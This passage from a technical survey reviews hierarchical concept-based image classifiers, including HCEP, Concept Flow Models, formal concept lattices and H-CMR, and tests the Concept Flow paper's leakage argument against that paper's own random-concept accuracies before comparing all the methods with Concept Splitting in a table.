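*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) introduces HCEP, which arranges a fixed set of concept vectors in the space of a vision-language model and identifies which of them make up an image's vector. Despite the similar name, HCEP is quite different from the Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM), which learns to compute a new vector for each concept in each image.

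HCEP builds on sparse coding, which approximates a vector by adding up a few entries from a list. If the entries are concept vectors, the selected ones serve as the explanation. Ordinary sparse coding ignores how the concepts are related, so it might select "apples" without "fruit". HCEP requires a hierarchy of concepts in advance, constructs a matching hierarchy of vectors and uses the hierarchy when selecting concepts. Concept Splitting, by contrast, is meant to discover the child concepts.

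The theory behind the method assumes that the correct concepts for an image form a single path from the root of the hierarchy, such as "food", "fruit", "apples". Under suitable conditions, hierarchical sparse coding then recovers the correct concepts, while ordinary sparse coding fails. In experiments on real images, HCEP found concepts with higher precision and recall than the comparison methods, and its classification accuracy was competitive. It also classified images better than those methods when there were few training examples.

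The single-path assumption suits a picture of one object, but a kitchen scene with apples and onions would need two paths, one through "fruit" and one through "vegetables".

### A separate set of concepts for each decision

In a flat model, any concept can influence any class. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, give the example of a model that used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to recognise a cat. They instead use a tree of decisions, each based only on its own concepts. The tree might first separate animals from vehicles, then pick out domesticated animals, and finally choose "cat".

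Wang and Paschke build the tree by averaging CLIP's vectors for each class and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. They then remove weak divisions, which leaves four branching nodes in the main experiments. A language model names the groups and proposes concepts for each class, and a sparse classifier selects the most useful concepts for each node. The method needs no human annotation beyond the task labels, although Wang and Paschke recommend checking the tree by hand in specialised fields.

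For an image vector **z**, node *v* computes the probabilities of its branches as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_v\,C_v\,\mathbf{z}}{T_v}\right)$$

The rows of *C*<sub>*v*</sub> are the node's concept vectors, *W*<sub>*v*</sub> contains their weights, and *T*<sub>*v*</sub> controls how close the node's probabilities are to 0 or 1. A class's score is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned constant for that class. If the three decisions leading to "cat" have probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.71.

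This model classified 65.7% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 65.1% for a flat model with the same backbone and the same total number of concepts. It used an average of 109 concepts per class, while the flat model used 358. The tree itself barely reduces accuracy, since a version in which every node receives the full image vector was nearly as accurate as an ordinary linear classifier. The choice of tree matters more, as grouping the bird species at random lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 60.4%.

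Shorter paths don't ensure sensible concepts. For a picture of bowling, the model activated "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards. For the weightlifting move "clean and jerk", it activated "child-sized cleaning tool", probably because of the word "clean". The branch probabilities can still show where a prediction was uncertain, as on one misclassified image where a node split 69% to 31%.

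Wang and Paschke did not test corrections, but a person could override a branch or change a concept at one node, and the effect would be easy to trace. A mistake near the root, however, limits the probability of every class below it. If the root gives animals a probability of 0.1, the product for "cat" can't exceed 0.1, however well the later nodes work.

### Why random concepts need more room in a tree

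Wang and Paschke also argue that a tree reduces leakage. They replace the concepts with random ones unrelated to the task. If a model is still accurate, its accuracy doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

The argument is easiest to follow for a flat model. Let the image vector **z** have *d* numbers, and let the rows of *C* be *R* random concept vectors. An ordinary linear classifier computes the class scores *V***z**, and the concept model computes *WC***z**. If *R* is at least *d* and the concept vectors point in sufficiently different directions, there is always a *W* for which

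$$W C = V$$

The concept model can then copy the ordinary classifier exactly, even though its concepts are meaningless. Wang and Paschke use a version of CLIP with 512 numbers per image, so 512 random concepts are enough.

A tree with *m* nodes divides its *R* concepts among them, so each node gets about *R*/*m*. A node can reproduce any classifier for its branches once it has *d* concepts, so the tree needs about *m* × *d* random concepts in total. A tree with four nodes therefore needs about 2,048, compared with 512 for the flat model.

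The paper states this result without a proof. The copying argument shows that *d* concepts per node are enough, but a barrier against leakage requires more, namely that fewer concepts are not enough. Wang and Paschke's own experiment shows that this is often false. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they used random English phrases as concepts and obtained these accuracies:

| Random concepts in total | Flat model | Tree with four nodes |
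|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 30% |
| 32 | 84% | 61% |
| 64 | 90% | 76% |
| 128 | 91% | 86% |
| 256 | 92% | 89% |
| 512 | 93% | 90% |

An ordinary linear classifier reaches about 95%. The flat model comes within 5 points of this with 64 random concepts, an eighth of the 512 that the argument implies are needed. A linear classifier for ten classes depends on at most nine directions, so the number of classes and how far apart they are matter more here than the vector's dimension.

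The factor of *m* fits the results much better. The tree needs about four times as many concepts as the flat model for similar accuracy: 32 instead of 8, 128 instead of 32, and 256 instead of 64. This is the expected ratio if each of the four nodes needs about as many concepts as the whole flat model.

That need not be true of other trees. Separating animals from vehicles is easier than telling ten classes apart, so a tree with many easy decisions might need far fewer than *m* times as many concepts. A tree with one very hard decision could have most of its concepts at that node. The theory also assumes that directions are random and spread evenly through the space, but CLIP's vectors for English phrases may cluster.

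The barrier can be weak, as on ImageNet, where a tree can achieve most of its accuracy with random phrases as concepts. The argument implies that a five-node tree would need 2,560 random concepts, but it reached 69.6% accuracy with only 1,000. Meaningful concepts raised its accuracy to 72.9%, compared with 73.0% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same backbone.

Wang and Paschke summarise such results by the relative improvement in accuracy when meaningful concepts replace random ones. On CIFAR-10, this is 20% for the tree and 2% for a flat model. But the two models are about equally accurate with meaningful concepts, at 92% and 91%, so the difference comes almost entirely from the tree's poor accuracy with random ones. This shows that the tree has less capacity to exploit meaningless concepts. In both models, though, the score for "whisker pads" can still contain information about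 other things, because it is a continuous number.

### Relations computed or learned from data

A hierarchy can also come from a table of which objects have which attributes. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, groups objects with all the attributes they share and orders the groups by inclusion. Suppose risotto and chilli contain vegetables, onions and rice, while chips contain only vegetables. All three recipes then form one group, with the attribute "vegetables". Below it is the group of risotto and chilli, which share all three attributes. The groups form a lattice, in which a group can have several parents, unlike in a tree.

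Vemuri and colleagues use such lattices to structure concept-based learning. The table fully determines the order, so no network has to learn it. But the order also reflects every regularity in the table, including accidental ones. In the example, this places rice below vegetables, which can also happen in Concept Splitting.

CHOQOLATE also derives structure from data. It finds that CLIP doesn't clearly separate a cat's "tail" from its "muzzle", so in any method that computes relations from CLIP's scores, two concepts may appear related only because CLIP confuses them.

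*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot et al., 2025) introduces the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), which learns a graph of relations between concepts, with logic rules that define some concepts in terms of others. For example, a rule might derive "contains fruit" from "contains apples". Correcting a concept can therefore change the concepts that depend on it. H-CMR needs labels for the concepts in its graph, so it organises known concepts and doesn't look for new ones.

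### Comparison with Concept Splitting

The methods differ most in what they need before training. Concept Splitting needs people to label coarse concepts on every training image, while most of the alternatives use a language model and CLIP instead. This saves labelling work when CLIP can recognise the concepts. On MNIST-ADD and PseudoKitchens, where Hill and colleagues could not get a label-free model to work, human labels for a few coarse concepts may be the safer starting point.

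Concept Splitting can also find a sub-concept that nobody listed, but a person then has to recognise and name it. The methods can't be ranked by the accuracies in their papers, because the backbones and concept lists differ.

| Method | Example of the two levels | Source of the hierarchy | Needed besides task labels | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Splitting with a HiCEM | Fruit, apples | Vectors of a trained CEM | Coarse concept labels for each image | Both levels, measured with a simulated expert |
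| Coarse-to-Fine CBM | Arctic fox, white fur | Table of classes and attributes | The table and CLIP | Possible at both levels, not measured |
| HIL-CBM | Dog, Tibetan mastiff | Categories from GPT-4 or the dataset | Concept lists from a language model, and CLIP | Categories and weights, two examples |
| HypCBM | Building, school | Positions in hyperbolic space | Concept lists from a language model, and a hyperbolic vision-language model | Suppression spreads to finer concepts, measured with a simulated expert |
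| HCEP | Fruit, apples | Given hierarchy of concepts | The hierarchy and a vision-language model | – |
| Concept Flow Model | Animals, cat | Similarity of classes in CLIP's space | Concept lists from a language model, and CLIP | Possible at each node, not measured |
| Formal concept lattices | Vegetables, vegetables with onions | Shared attributes | Table of objects and attributes | – |
| CHOQOLATE | – | Structure derived from data | – | – |
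| Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner | Concepts and others defined from them | Learned graph of rules | Concept labels | Can change dependent concepts |
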